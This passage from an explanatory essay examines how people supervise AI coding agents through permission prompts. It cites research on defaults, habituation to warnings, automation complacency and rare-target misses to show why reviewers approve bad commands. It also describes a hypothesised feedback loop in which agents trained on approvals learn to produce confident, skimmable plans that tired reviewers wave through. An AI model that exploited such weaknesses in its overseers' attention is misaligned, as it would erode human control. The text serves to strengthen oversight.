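Only the two versions that listed the protective option first did significantly better than the original. Adding a concrete example, warning images or links to further explanation made no reliable difference. The red "Notice" had the lowest rate, and Stavova and colleagues suggest that some users may have taken it as a warning against turning detection on.

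Swapping the order raised acceptance by 15.3 percentage points, so at least about 15% of the answers depended on which option came first. Three quarters of users chose "enable" even when it was second, so the order didn't sway most of them. The researchers counted installations of a test version, whose users may be more technical than most, and each user answered a one-time question. We also can't tell from the experiment which order gave more users what they wanted, because the researchers measured what people chose and not whether they understood the choice.

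Machuletz and Böhme (2020), in *Multiple Purposes, Multiple Problems*, measured what people remembered about their choice. They asked 150 computer science students in Austria and Germany to try out a flight-search website, without mentioning that the study was about privacy. A cookie dialog blocked the site until the student answered. Two versions of the dialog listed the same three purposes for collecting data, all unticked. One had a bright yellow "Select all and confirm" button next to a gray "Confirm selection" button. The control version had no yellow button.

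With the yellow button, 54.0% of students accepted all three purposes, compared with 23.1% in the control group. When asked shortly afterward what they had agreed to, 73.5% of the students shown the button recalled correctly, compared with 90.0% of the control group. Among those who clicked the button, only 55.6% recalled correctly. Students shown the button regretted their choice more once the researchers told them what they had accepted, while regret in the control group did not reliably change.

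The yellow button also appeared in a third version of the dialog, which had only one purpose. Across the two versions with the button, 19 of the 55 students who clicked it had first ticked at least one box by hand, but the button accepted everything regardless of what they had ticked.

The yellow button changed the effort involved as well as the color, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Students in the control group who wanted to accept everything had to tick three boxes and then confirm, while the yellow button did it all in one click. The single click may also have hurt recall, because ticking boxes one by one is more memorable. Machuletz and Böhme argue that if computer science students fall for the design, the general public will do worse. That is plausible, but they did not test it.

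### What approving an agent's actions has in common with a wizard

The programmer who asked Claude Code to run the tests and clean up old branches went through something much like a wizard. The prompts came one after another in the same form, and the same short answer got past each of them. The prompt for `npm test` listed Yes first, and three of its four options approved the action in some way. The ESET results suggest that this order has some effect, though a programmer deciding about a familiar project may have firmer opinions than a person installing antivirus software.

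Approving an action also takes less effort than redirecting the agent. Approval takes one keystroke, while redirecting means refusing and typing a reason. The yellow button in the cookie experiment created a similar imbalance by making it as quick to accept everything as to refuse everything.

Permission prompts also interrupt people who are trying to do something else. Scanlon's users ignored explanations because they were focused on getting their work done, and in its guide, Microsoft asks designers to consider whether they must interrupt the user. A programmer waiting for a cleanup sees the prompt as an obstacle to it. That could explain why people approve some prompts without reading them even on their first day of using an agent, before repetition has made them inattentive.

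Finally, the wording of the approval option is closer to Next than to the specific labels Microsoft recommends. Claude Code offered the same Yes for the test run and for the branch deletion. Microsoft's guide allows Yes and No as button labels, but an answer such as "Delete shared branches" would fit its advice on commitments better, and the programmer could hardly avoid reading it.

### Where the comparison breaks down

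A wizard's designer chooses each default once, and every user sees the same page. The designer can watch people use it, count how many change the answer, and correct a bad default. Scanlon's team usually needed several rounds of testing, and had never got a wizard right on the first try. By the time someone clicks Next, the default has probably suited thousands of others. An AI agent, by contrast, writes a new proposal each time. Its maker can test how well the model behaves in general, but nobody has tested this command in this project before the prompt appears. A person who clicks Approve without reading the proposal is therefore relying on the agent's general reliability, and how much trust a good record deserves is a separate problem.

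For this reason, Microsoft's test for unnecessary wizard pages doesn't carry over to agent approvals. If almost nobody changes a wizard's default, the designer can usually remove the page, because the next user will face the same question and probably give the same answer. A long run of approvals is weaker evidence that a prompt is unnecessary. The careful reviewer in the earlier example approved 98.6% of requests and still caught four out of five bad actions. A team might reasonably stop asking about `npm test`, which changes little from one run to the next. But fifty harmless branch deletions wouldn't be a good reason to stop asking about them, since the next one may name different branches.

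Wizards are also finite and usually short. Microsoft suggests telling users that they are on step 2 of 5, and recommends shorter wizards for tasks that people perform often. But people use coding agents all day, and the number of prompts depends on what the agent decides to do. In OpenAI's illustrative snapshot, manual approval would have interrupted users 720 times in 10,000 actions.

The most serious difference is the harm a careless click can do. Until the commit page, a wizard's user can go back or cancel, so clicking Next too quickly does little harm. Microsoft prefers wizards with a single point of commitment. Under per-action approval, the agent acts as soon as the person says yes, so every prompt is a commit page. The damage still varies by action. Version control can usually reverse an edit to a file, but a branch deleted from the shared server may be gone unless a colleague has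 a copy. Plan approval is closer to a wizard in this respect, because the person can revise the plan before the agent changes anything, though the agent has yet to write the exact commands.

A wizard page usually lists the alternatives, such as several types of printer, while a permission prompt shows one proposal and leaves the person to think of the alternatives. If the programmer wanted to delete only local branches, the prompt has no option for that. The programmer has to notice that the command reaches the shared server, refuse, and explain.

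In other respects, the agent's user is better off. A person setting up a network may have no idea which answer is right, while a programmer often knows the project and always knows something about what they asked for. The text of each prompt also varies with the action, so an attentive reader has something to notice. People may therefore be more likely to spot a bad answer in a permission prompt than in a wizard, though missing one may do more harm.

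### In what sense Approve is a default

If nobody answers a permission prompt, the action doesn't run. So if "default" means what happens when the person does nothing, the default is refusal, or at least delay. Based on the donation studies, we would then expect people to approve too little. Yet Claude Code users approve 97% of prompts. Nearly all of those actions may well be harmless, but this default clearly isn't reducing approvals much.

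One reason is that an unanswered permission prompt immediately holds up work the person wants done, whereas a person can leave a donor form in a drawer for years without inconvenience. Students in Machuletz and Böhme's experiment likewise couldn't reach the website without answering the cookie dialog, and the yellow button offered a quick way through.

Approve is a default in the other sense, the answer a person gives by confirming what is already proposed. All three of Johnson and Goldstein's causes can lead people to approve. Approving takes less effort than working out and describing an alternative. The proposal may look like a recommendation, because the agent presumably chose the command for a reason. A user who has asked for a cleanup may already think of it as nearly done, so refusing feels like giving something up. These are plausible extensions of the donation research, which did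 not examine people supervising a machine.

A designer could weaken some of these pressures, for example by listing No first. However, the ESET experiment suggests that changing the order changes people's answers without telling them more about the choice. Suppose listing No first turned 15% of the careful reviewer's approvals into refusals, whether the action was good or bad. Out of 1,000 requests, that reviewer would refuse about 148 more good actions and catch, on average, 0.15 more bad ones. The catch rate would rise from 80% to 83%, while d′ would fall from 3.2 to about 2.0.

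Making refusal easier is more promising if it helps people act on a doubt they already have. A prompt for the branch deletion could offer "Delete only my local branches" as a third answer, so that a programmer who noticed the problem would not have to write an explanation. This would do little for anyone who hadn't noticed it, and it would work only if the program could predict which alternative the user would probably want.

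Defaults in the strict sense do matter for the settings that determine whether a prompt appears at all. New Claude Code users who change nothing now get automated review, while new Codex users who change nothing remain the reviewers. The research on defaults applies more directly here, because a person can accept the setting without ever making a decision. Still, the many Claude Code sessions run with permission checks skipped suggest that people do leave a default that annoys them. Answering "Don't ask again" also changes the default, so that the command runs instead of waiting when the user does nothing.

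## Habituation to repeated prompts

Habituation is a weakening response to a stimulus that keeps recurring without consequence. It develops with repetition, whereas a highlighted button or a preselected answer can sway people the first time they see a dialog. Approving a permission prompt usually has no bad consequence, because nearly all the actions are harmless. Researchers have used brain scanners, eye trackers and people's own phones to measure habituation to security warnings, which interrupt people much as permission prompts do. Attention to a warning drops as early as the second showing and recovers only partly overnight.

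### Habituation, fatigue and deciding not to read

*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) describes habituation as a basic form of learning found in every organism studied, down to single cells. An animal that stops reacting to irrelevant sights and sounds saves energy for the ones that matter. Habituation happens without decision or awareness. It differs from a habit, which is a learned action triggered by a cue, such as pressing Enter when a box appears. At a permission prompt, a programmer can look less closely because of habituation and press Enter out of habit.

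Fatigue makes people worse at handling everything on the screen, while habituation affects only their response to the familiar stimulus and others like it. Rest repairs fatigue, but a break also reduces habituation, so a better way to tell them apart is to show the person something unfamiliar. A habituated person will look at it properly, but a tired one will still handle it badly.

People may also skip a text because they have decided that reading it is pointless. In *Do Users Read License Agreements?*, Sauro analyzed logs from about 2,500 people installing consumer software. They spent a median of 6 seconds on the license page, and he estimated that no more than 8% could have read it in full. He points out that nobody can negotiate these licenses, so a user who wants the software has to accept. *Will Increased Disclosure Help?*, which tracked 47,399 households' visits to 81 online software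 retailers, found that terms that were easier to find were only about 0.36 percent more likely to attract a reader, as one would expect if most people had already decided not to read.

Someone who has made that decision can reverse it when the stakes change. A habituated person may not notice that they have changed.

### How fast attention falls

Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) used functional MRI, which tracks blood flow as a sign of brain activity, while people looked at security warnings (*How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*). Activity in the brain's visual processing areas dropped sharply after the second showing, according to the abstract reprinted in Schneier's *How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers* (2015). "Polymorphic" warnings, which change their appearance, held people's attention better.

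Some of the same researchers then scanned 15 people on five consecutive days. Each day, participants saw 40 warnings four times each, mixed in with pictures of ordinary software. Half the warnings always looked the same, while the rest changed between showings by adding a symbol, turning red, jiggling or zooming in. An eye tracker counted fixations, the moments when the gaze rests on one spot. People make fewer of them when they look at a familiar image.

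The average number of fixations fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.4 on the fifth. Within a day, each repetition reduced the count by about 0.25, a total of about 0.76 between the first and fourth showings. Overnight, people regained 0.37 fixations on average, about half of what they had lost. By the fifth day, the brain scans no longer showed significant overnight recovery. Changing a warning's appearance slowed the decline by about a third, from 0.31 fixations per repetition to 0.20, but didn't make attention recover more overnight.

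Participants in the scanner had nothing at stake, and few people see 160 warnings on a normal day, so Vance and colleagues ran a second experiment. Students installed and ranked three phone apps every weekday for three weeks. The researchers had built the app store but told the students it was independent. Before each installation, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The rules prohibited four permissions, including charging purchases to the student's credit card and selling their browsing data. Every student passed a quiz on these rules before starting and was told that they could lose course credit for reviewing too many dangerous apps.

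The analysis covered 102 students, who saw just under five permission warnings a day. Over the three weeks, the share of forbidden requests that students refused fell from 87% to 55% when their warnings always looked the same, and from 87% to 76% when the warnings varied among 16 designs. The odds of refusing were about twice as high for a warning that came after a break of at least a day, though this estimate is imprecise.

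These percentages are catch rates. Vance and colleagues don't report how often students refused harmless apps, so we can't calculate d′ or tell whether students had stopped noticing the forbidden permissions or had become more willing to accept them. Both are plausible, because nobody who installed a forbidden app came to any harm. The researchers call the second explanation "crying wolf" and reply that students who saw varied warnings also came to no harm, yet kept refusing at a high rate. That is a good reason to attribute the gap between the groups to the designs. But refusal rates fell in both groups, and some of that decline may come from a growing belief that the warnings were empty, which a new design can't correct.

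### From one dialog to the next

Students became less careful even though the app permissions changed, so a new command in each permission prompt may not keep people alert either. Vance and colleagues also summarize an earlier experiment in which people saw the same dialog many times in quick succession. When its contents changed, only 14% noticed immediately. In a follow-up, the share who noticed fell by about two thirds when the dialog was shown more often.

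Habituation to one dialog can even weaken a person's response to a similar one they have never seen, which psychologists call generalization. In *The Fog of Warnings*, Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019) tested this by paying 600 people online to sort pictures of Batman into photographs and cartoons. After each picture, a small box showed their score, and they had to click to continue. After either the first or the fifteenth picture, a single security warning appeared instead of the box. The researchers compared four warnings, two of which looked much like the score box.

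| Warning | Accepted after picture 1 | Accepted after picture 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Website asks for the user's location (similar look) | 25% | 46% |
| Website asks to install a browser extension (similar look) | 25% | 39% |
| Save a program file (different look) | 3% | 3% |
| Open a spreadsheet containing macros (different look) | 13% | 8% |

Seeing fourteen harmless score boxes made people more likely to accept the warnings that resembled them. The rise was clear for the location request and borderline for the extension, while the other two warnings showed no statistically significant change. To check for fatigue, the researchers showed another group a picture of a yellow duck instead of the warning. People responded to it about as slowly after the fifteenth picture as after the first, so they were not just tired or rushing through everything. However, the four warnings also asked for different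 things, and an unexpected program file may have seemed suspicious whatever the box looked like.

A much larger field experiment had already suggested that habits spread in this way. In *Trained to accept?*, Böhme and Köpsell (2010) showed 80,000 users of an online privacy tool one of 12 versions of a consent dialog (a 2 × 2 × 3 design). People were less likely to consent when the button labels presented the choice as voluntary. Polite wording also made them less likely to consent, even though social psychologists had found that politeness makes people more willing to comply.

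Böhme and Köpsell argue that people have clicked through so many license agreements that they blindly accept whatever looks like one. Polite wording may have persuaded a few readers, but it also made the dialog look less like a license, and the second effect was stronger. The researchers used response times and visits to the online help to separate considered answers from automatic ones. More than half of the users answered in under 8 seconds, too little time to read the whole notice, even though they had chosen to use a privacy tool and so presumably cared more than most about what they were agreeing to. The experiment shows that the wording affected users' answers. But nobody measured how many license agreements each user had clicked through, so the claim that those agreements had trained people to accept is an inference.

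Claude Code's prompt for running `npm test` looks like its prompt for deleting a shared branch, so a programmer who has approved fifty test runs may already be habituated to the deletion prompt the first time it appears.

### Short notices before and after installation

If people click through a familiar sequence without looking, a message might work better once the sequence is over. Good, Grossklags and colleagues tested this in *Noticing Notice* (2007) with 222 people, mostly students, who went through the installation of a weather program, a browser toolbar and a file-sharing program. The programs resembled real ones whose license agreements disclosed behavior associated with spyware. The 64 people in the control group saw only the full license. Everyone else also saw a short summary, either on the opening screen or just after installation, when they could still uninstall.

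Afterward, the researchers showed everyone the summaries and asked which programs they would install. In the table, a program counts as regretted if a person had kept it but then said they would not install it.

| Program | Outcome | License only | Summary before | Summary after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | Kept | 70.3% | 29.5% | 22.5% |
| | Kept and regretted | 68.8% | 20.5% | 17.5% |
| Toolbar | Kept | 90.6% | 71.8% | 67.5% |
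| | Kept and regretted | 34.4% | 12.8% | 8.8% |
| File sharing | Kept | 85.9% | 30.8% | 23.8% |
| | Kept and regretted | 70.3% | 20.5% | 12.5% |

Both summaries prevented most of the regretted installations, and the differences between showing the summary before and after installation are small enough to be chance. Reading times differ more clearly. For the weather program, people who saw the summary first and installed anyway spent an average of 3.4 seconds on it, while those who declined spent 59.2 seconds. When the summary came afterward, even people who kept the program spent 14.5 seconds on it. Good and colleagues suggest that people absorbed in installing something don't notice an extra screen, and become receptive again once they finish. By then, some may feel too invested in the program to remove it.

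Everyone who uninstalled the software after reading the summary shown after installation had already clicked through a license containing the same information. Habituation to licenses likely helps explain why they didn't act on it the first time, but the summary was also shorter and easier to understand, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. A notice shown after an AI agent acts is useful only if the user can still undo the action.

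### Warnings that people heed

Many people heed browser warnings, which suggests that repetition doesn't make inattention inevitable. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) analyzed more than 25 million warnings in Firefox and Chrome. Users continued past a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and a quarter of Chrome's. For SSL warnings, which appear when the browser can't establish a trustworthy encrypted connection, the share was a third in Firefox and 70% in Chrome. Akhawe and Felt concluded that security warnings can be effective in practice and that designers shouldn't give up on them.

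The two browsers have different users, which could explain some of the gap. But when Google later redesigned Chrome's SSL warning to steer people toward the safe choice, the share of users who heeded it rose from 37% to 62%. Design therefore has a large effect, even on people who have seen many warnings.

Browser users may still become habituated to warnings despite these figures. Akhawe and Felt found that people heeded the most common SSL error least, and took this as a sign of warning fatigue. A click-through rate also has the same weakness as an approval rate, because it doesn't separate users who continue to a harmless site with a faulty certificate from users who continue and are attacked. The browser data suggest that people will stop for a warning that is distinctive and usually justified. A permission prompt that looks like every other prompt and nearly always concerns a harmless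 command lacks both qualities.

### What to expect from permission prompts

Habituation should lower a reviewer's catch rate over a session, and experiments on coding sessions can test this directly. The app-store experiment gives a rough idea of the possible size. With unchanging warnings, each one a student saw multiplied the odds of refusing a forbidden permission by e^(−0.027), a fall of about 2.7%. (Odds are the chance of refusing divided by the chance of accepting.) With varied warnings, the fall was about 1.2%. If the same rates applied to the careful reviewer, who starts with a catch rate of 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, then after n identical-looking prompts the odds would be

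4 × e^(−0.027n).

After 50 prompts, the catch rate would be about 51%, or 69% if the prompts varied in appearance. At the ratio in OpenAI's snapshot, 50 prompts correspond to about 700 agent actions. The real decline could be faster, because the students had a night to recover after every five warnings or so. It could be slower, because a programmer has more to lose in a real project than a student does in a ranking exercise. The approval rate would hardly change, so an employer would have trouble seeing the decline in ordinary logs.

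Reviewers will probably do better after time away from the prompts. A programmer is more likely to catch a bad command first thing in the morning than after a long run of approvals, though during a busy week the chance of catching one may be lower each morning than the morning before. The experiments tested breaks of a day or more, so we can't infer from them whether a coffee break would help.

Showing fewer prompts should also help. *The security cost of cheap user interaction* treats attention as a scarce resource and argues that every false alarm or needless interruption leaves less of it for other messages. Whoever adds the interruption doesn't bear that loss. Habits carry over from one kind of prompt to another, so a cookie dialog or an installer could make a programmer less attentive to an agent's prompts. The agent's maker can do little about this except make its own prompts rarer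 and less like those of other software.

A distinctive look should be most useful when it signals danger. Suppose a program gives 50 of 1,000 prompts a special appearance, and those 50 include 4 of the 5 bad actions. About 1 in 12 of the special prompts is then bad. By the earlier formula, spending 20 seconds on one is worthwhile if a bad action would set the user back by more than about 6 minutes of work. If the program had picked the 50 prompts at random, the threshold would still be 1.6 hours. But the remaining bad action is now hidden among 950 ordinary-looking prompts, which the reviewer has more reason to skim.

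The special prompts also have to differ enough from routine ones that habituation doesn't carry over to them. A later article, also called *The Fog of Warnings*, reports three further experiments in which less habituation carried over to warnings that looked different or required a different kind of response. A prompt to delete shared branches could ask the programmer to type a branch's name instead of choosing Yes.

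### Why constant variation can become routine

Varying every prompt at random would be easier than detecting danger, and the app-store experiment suggests that variation helps for at least three weeks. But even the students who saw varied warnings became less careful, although the set of designs changed every four days. Those students saw about 70 warnings in all. A programmer who answers 50 prompts a day would see each of the 16 designs more than 45 times in the same period.

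By then the variation would be familiar too. People learn to ignore whatever has not led to anything relevant, and a jiggling red box that appears before both safe and dangerous commands gives them no reason to look harder. Similarly, Good and colleagues expected that using enhanced notices for everything during software installation would weaken the ones that warn of the greatest risks.

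## Automation complacency and automation bias

Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants, usually while busy with other tasks. Automation bias means following an automated recommendation instead of looking for evidence oneself. Psychologists developed both ideas largely by studying people who supervise machines, such as pilots with automated cockpits. Complacency differs from habituation, in which a programmer barely notices a permission prompt. A complacent programmer may notice the prompt but approve it anyway because the agent has nearly always been right.

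Critics doubt that complacency explains anything, and participants in the best-known experiments watched gauges rather than answering prompts. Both problems limit what we can learn from the research about approving an agent's actions.

### Omission and commission errors

People who rely on automation can miss a problem because the system did not flag it, which is an omission error. They can also do the wrong thing because the system advised it, which is a commission error.

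Suppose an agent can edit files in its sandbox without approval, and it overwrites a configuration file that the programmer needed. The programmer makes an omission error if no prompt appears and they never look at the list of changes. Now suppose the agent asks to delete twelve branches, one of them named after a colleague. The programmer makes a commission error if they approve the request without reading the list, because they relied on the agent's proposal instead of checking for a reason to refuse, which was on the screen.

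Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research on automation complacency and automation bias in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They concluded that automation bias leads to errors of both omission and commission when a decision aid is imperfect, and that bias and complacency overlap because both depend on where people direct their attention.

### The 1993 experiment

By the 1970s, NASA's aviation incident reporting system had a category for complacency, defined as self-satisfaction that may make a person less vigilant because they wrongly assume that all is well. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) offered the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people worse at catching failures. Forty people took part in its two experiments, which used a flight simulation on a personal computer.

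In the experiment with several tasks, described in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), 24 adults used a joystick to keep a target in the center of a window and switched pumps to keep two fuel tanks at the right level. Meanwhile, an automated system monitored four gauges for malfunctions, which occurred 16 times every 10 minutes. When it detected one, a red light came on and the computer fixed the fault. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had 10 seconds to notice the gauge and press a key. The researchers told participants to focus on the joystick and the fuel, but warned them that the automation was imperfect and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

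For some participants, the automation detected the same number of malfunctions in every 10-minute block, either 14 of 16 (87.5%) or 9 of 16 (56.25%). For the others, it alternated between these two levels from one block to the next. Both groups therefore had to catch an average of 4.5 malfunctions per block. The researchers expected the group with constant reliability to do worse, because people tend to form an early view of something that always behaves the same way and then stop questioning it.

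The groups did not differ significantly in the first block, but in each of the remaining eleven, the group with varying reliability caught significantly more failures. Its detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the constant-reliability group's stayed low. The researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, and the constant-reliability group improved but did not catch up.

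Whether the constant automation caught 56% or 87.5% of malfunctions made no significant difference, which surprised the researchers. The experiment is therefore evidence that people check unchanging automation too little, but not that they check it less when it is more reliable. But with so few people at each reliability level, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

When people only had to watch the gauges, they caught failures very efficiently, and the automation's reliability had no effect. Constant reliability made them worse at catching failures only when they also had other work to attend to.

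### Why attention goes elsewhere

Parasuraman and Manzey attribute this to competing demands. If a participant neglects the joystick, the target visibly drifts, but neglecting a gauge usually causes no trouble because the automation handles it. Participants therefore shift their attention to the manual tasks, and each uneventful stretch seems to confirm that choice. Unnoticed failures have the same effect, so a person can grow more confident in a system that is failing.

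The same reinforcement can occur without automation. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, describes a near miss on a British railway in 2015. A team of track workers had walked back without incident from their work site while trains were running, so they assumed they could safely do it again after lunch.

According to Parasuraman and Manzey, complacency and automation bias both affect experts as well as novices. Simple practice doesn't overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, which occurs in teams as well as individuals. An employer who reminds everyone to read the prompts therefore probably won't reduce careless approvals much. Reducing the reviewer's other work has better support, at least from the gauge experiments.

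### How much checking is enough

A person can check as often as they should and still miss a failure. Moray and Inagaki argued in 2000 that a person is complacent only if they look less often than an optimal observer would, given everything else that needs attention. In the gauge experiment, a fault lasted 10 seconds. Someone who glanced at the gauges every 30 seconds would catch only a third of the faults, but that might be the best schedule if the joystick and the pumps needed the rest of the time. In a passage quoted by Aerossurance, Moray and Inagaki object that to call such behavior complacent is to "blame the operator for failure to detect signals" when the system's design may be at fault.

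According to *Complacency*, an article in the online aviation safety reference SKYbrary, the optimal rate is also very difficult to define rigorously for people who supervise automation, because it depends on how the system is changing at the time.

The original experiment partly answers the objection. Both groups had the same tasks and instructions and, on average, the same number of failures to catch. Parasuraman and colleagues reported in 1992 that the group whose automation varied in reliability caught far more failures without doing measurably worse on the joystick or fuel tasks. The group with constant reliability could apparently have checked more without doing much worse on those tasks. But a study of 24 people might miss a small decline, and participants had been told to focus on tasks other than monitoring.

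*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* tests the objection more directly. Its model scores each way of dividing attention between the tasks, and the best strategy is the same however reliable the automation is. In earlier experimental data, people with constant, highly reliable automation divided their attention less efficiently, as one would expect if they were complacent. But they became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made them less efficient. They may have started with a poor strategy and slowly improved it.

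### Does the word explain anything?

Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, argued more broadly that complacency is a folk model, an everyday idea that sounds like an explanation but only replaces one label with another. Complacency is supposed to explain why a pilot missed a warning, but the missed warning is also the evidence that the pilot was complacent. No observation could prove such an explanation wrong, and people can easily apply it to situations it was never meant to cover. Dekker and Hollnagel recommended that researchers concentrate more on what people do and less on states of mind that they can only infer.

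Definitions of complacency give them some support. SKYbrary lists meanings from different authors, including overconfidence, self-satisfaction and a low index of suspicion, none of which identifies a mechanism. Accident investigators also use the word freely. When British rail investigators classified accidents and incidents involving track workers since 2005, they listed "complacency and over familiarity" as a factor in 75% of them. A factor that common does little to explain why one job went wrong and another didn't.

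Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 that researchers can test claims about such concepts because they can measure them separately from performance, through behavior, physiology and people's own reports. They were defending situation awareness (knowing what is going on around you), mental workload and trust in automation, so their reply supports the concept of complacency only indirectly.

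The 1993 experiment is a better defense because the researchers predicted that the two groups would start out alike and then diverge, and the results could have proved them wrong. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) offers a partial mechanism. It describes a neural-network simulation of human performance that reproduces the basic complacency effect, as well as the effects of varying reliability, task complexity and occasionally handing control back to the operator.

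Dekker and Hollnagel's criticism therefore applies well to accident reports, where investigators infer complacency from a single miss, but less well to experiments that compare conditions. Likewise, "the user was complacent" is a poor explanation of one bad approval at a permission prompt, but a lower catch rate among reviewers who have a second task would be evidence about what to change.

### Rare targets are easy to miss

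Gauge failures were common by the standards of permission prompts, since even the more reliable automation missed two malfunctions every 10 minutes. Research on visual search covers much rarer events. In a 2005 article in *Nature*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner reported that people searching cluttered images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this increase in misses the low-prevalence effect.

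The pooled search experiments described earlier found that when targets are rare, people lean toward answering that there is no target. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, contrasts this with a different reaction to rarity, in which people widen a category to include borderline cases as clear ones disappear. A reviewer who reacted that way would refuse more harmless commands. The high approval rate for Claude Code prompts suggests this is not the usual problem.

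The effect can be much larger for some kinds of target. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analyzed millions of searches from a baggage-screening game. Players looked for 78 illegal items, 30 of which each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. They spotted those 30 items only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players may have missed the rarest items partly because they had so little practice recognizing them.

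Permission prompts are meant to catch both common and rare bad actions. A programmer who regularly catches an agent editing the wrong file may still miss the first command that sends a password to an outside server. Measuring the catch rate on common mistakes would therefore overstate how reliably programmers catch rare ones.

Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that many misses of rare targets are slips made by answering too quickly. People caught their mistakes when they could correct their last answer. A permission system could imitate this by holding an approved command for a few seconds and offering a Cancel button. That would help a programmer who saw the problem while pressing Yes, but not one who never looked at the command.

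Planted targets also help people find similar real ones. In their last experiment, Becker and colleagues tested whether this depended on telling people afterward where the planted target had been. Their results suggest that planted targets work by making targets seem more common, and that feedback alone does not explain the benefit. Planted commands might therefore improve reviewing mainly by leading programmers to expect bad commands.

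### Bainbridge's irony

Complacency makes people check less, and automation can also make them less able to check well. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the second problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). As automation takes over more of a job, people get less practice at it, yet they still have to step in when the automation fails. Better automation can therefore leave them less prepared for the failures that remain.

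Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, restate her argument as three ironies. The more advanced a control system is, the more crucial the human contribution becomes. A designer who tries to eliminate the operator still leaves that person the tasks nobody knew how to automate, often without adequate support. A company installs automation because it does the job more reliably or cheaply than a person, then asks the person to make sure the automation works.

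All three apply to a programmer supervising a coding agent. Someone who has let an agent write every version-control command for a year may no longer remember which option turns a local deletion into one on the shared server. Reading the prompt then raises the catch rate by less, so by the earlier formula for when reading is worth the time, the programmer also has less reason to read it.

In another experiment in their 1992 report, Parasuraman and colleagues automated one of the simulator's tasks for 10 minutes at a time, then returned it to manual control, and found no sustained loss of performance. But 10 minutes is hardly long enough to forget anything, so we can't infer from this result how quickly such skills fade over months of working with an agent.

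### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's irony to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent's user has to judge its actions, follow its plan and anticipate the consequences while pursuing their own goal. The agent produces material faster than the user can review it. As the user hands over more of the work, they get less practice at the skills they need to judge it.

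Their case rests on several kinds of evidence, including research on people losing skills after extended use of automation, software developers' accounts of losing touch with their code, and an early study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Most of this evidence concerns people who delegate work to AI, not people who approve its actions. A reviewer who still wrote code every day might lose little skill by answering approval prompts. The slogan therefore fits the ordinary user of a coding agent better than it fits a separate reviewer.

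Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers train models partly on human feedback and may treat approvals as a sign of success. Tired reviewers tend to approve confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, so training on their approvals would teach the agent to produce more of both, which would make later reviewers less careful. This could happen without any developer intending it, but only if approvals influence training or evaluation. Mitchell and colleagues present the loop as a risk, not as something they have observed.

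They anticipate the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks the user to authorize actions in the middle of a changing plan. They add that agents are changing too fast for people to adapt. The difference in task makes adaptation harder but doesn't rule it out. People might, for instance, learn which kinds of commands need a careful look.

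Their remedies fall into two groups. Some try to make the user think harder when deciding. With a "pre-commitment" step, for example, the user records their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation. A programmer might write "only my local branches" and then compare the agent's command with it. This counters commission errors because the programmer has to form a judgment before seeing a proposal they could follow. It also takes time, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that users may dislike systems that reduce overreliance.

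Other remedies change the job. Users can regularly do the underlying work without AI, rotate between tasks, or leave the reviewing to someone who doesn't benefit from the approval. Employers can drop productivity targets that discourage scrutiny. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend training people to notice when their attention flags. But Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training does not prevent automation bias, which is a reason to expect less from training than from changes to the job.

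### From watching gauges to answering prompts

A participant in the gauge experiment could miss a failure by not looking at the gauge. Participants didn't have to respond, and the chance to do so ended after 10 seconds. A permission prompt pauses the agent until the programmer responds, so the programmer can finish other work first. This removes the most obvious cause of omission errors, at least for actions that trigger a prompt.

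An approval prompt forces the programmer to respond, but they can do so without inspecting the command. Approving a bad proposal is therefore more like a commission error than like failing to notice a gauge reading, and research on automation bias fits it better than the complacency experiments do. The resemblance is imperfect because a decision aid advises a person who has to make a decision anyway, whereas the agent asks permission to carry out a decision it has already made.

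Prompts also make Moray and Inagaki's standard easier to apply. The optimal schedule for checking gauges depends on how quickly each one can change and on what the other tasks require at that moment. A prompt is a single occasion for checking, so a rough standard is whether the benefit of reading it justifies the time and effort. The sensible skimmer described earlier would meet that standard.

With these differences in mind, the research suggests some predictions that experiments on permission prompts could test.

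Reviewers probably catch a smaller share of bad actions as the agent becomes more reliable. The evidence comes mainly from studies of visual search, since the gauge experiment found no effect of reliability level. However, the automation in that experiment failed far more often than a good coding agent does, and the researchers thought complacency could still limit performance at reliabilities between 99% and 100%.

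When bad actions are rarer, fewer can get through even if the reviewer catches a smaller share of them. In the 2005 search experiment, people missed a much larger share of targets when targets were rare, but they missed only about 3 per 1,000 images, compared with 35 when targets were common. The table applies the same reasoning to the careful reviewer from the earlier example. The catch rates in its last two rows are assumptions.

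| Agent | Bad requests per 1,000 | Catch rate | Bad actions approved per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 80% | 1.0 |
| Twice as reliable | 2.5 | 50% | 1.25 |
| Ten times as reliable | 0.5 | 0% | 0.5 |

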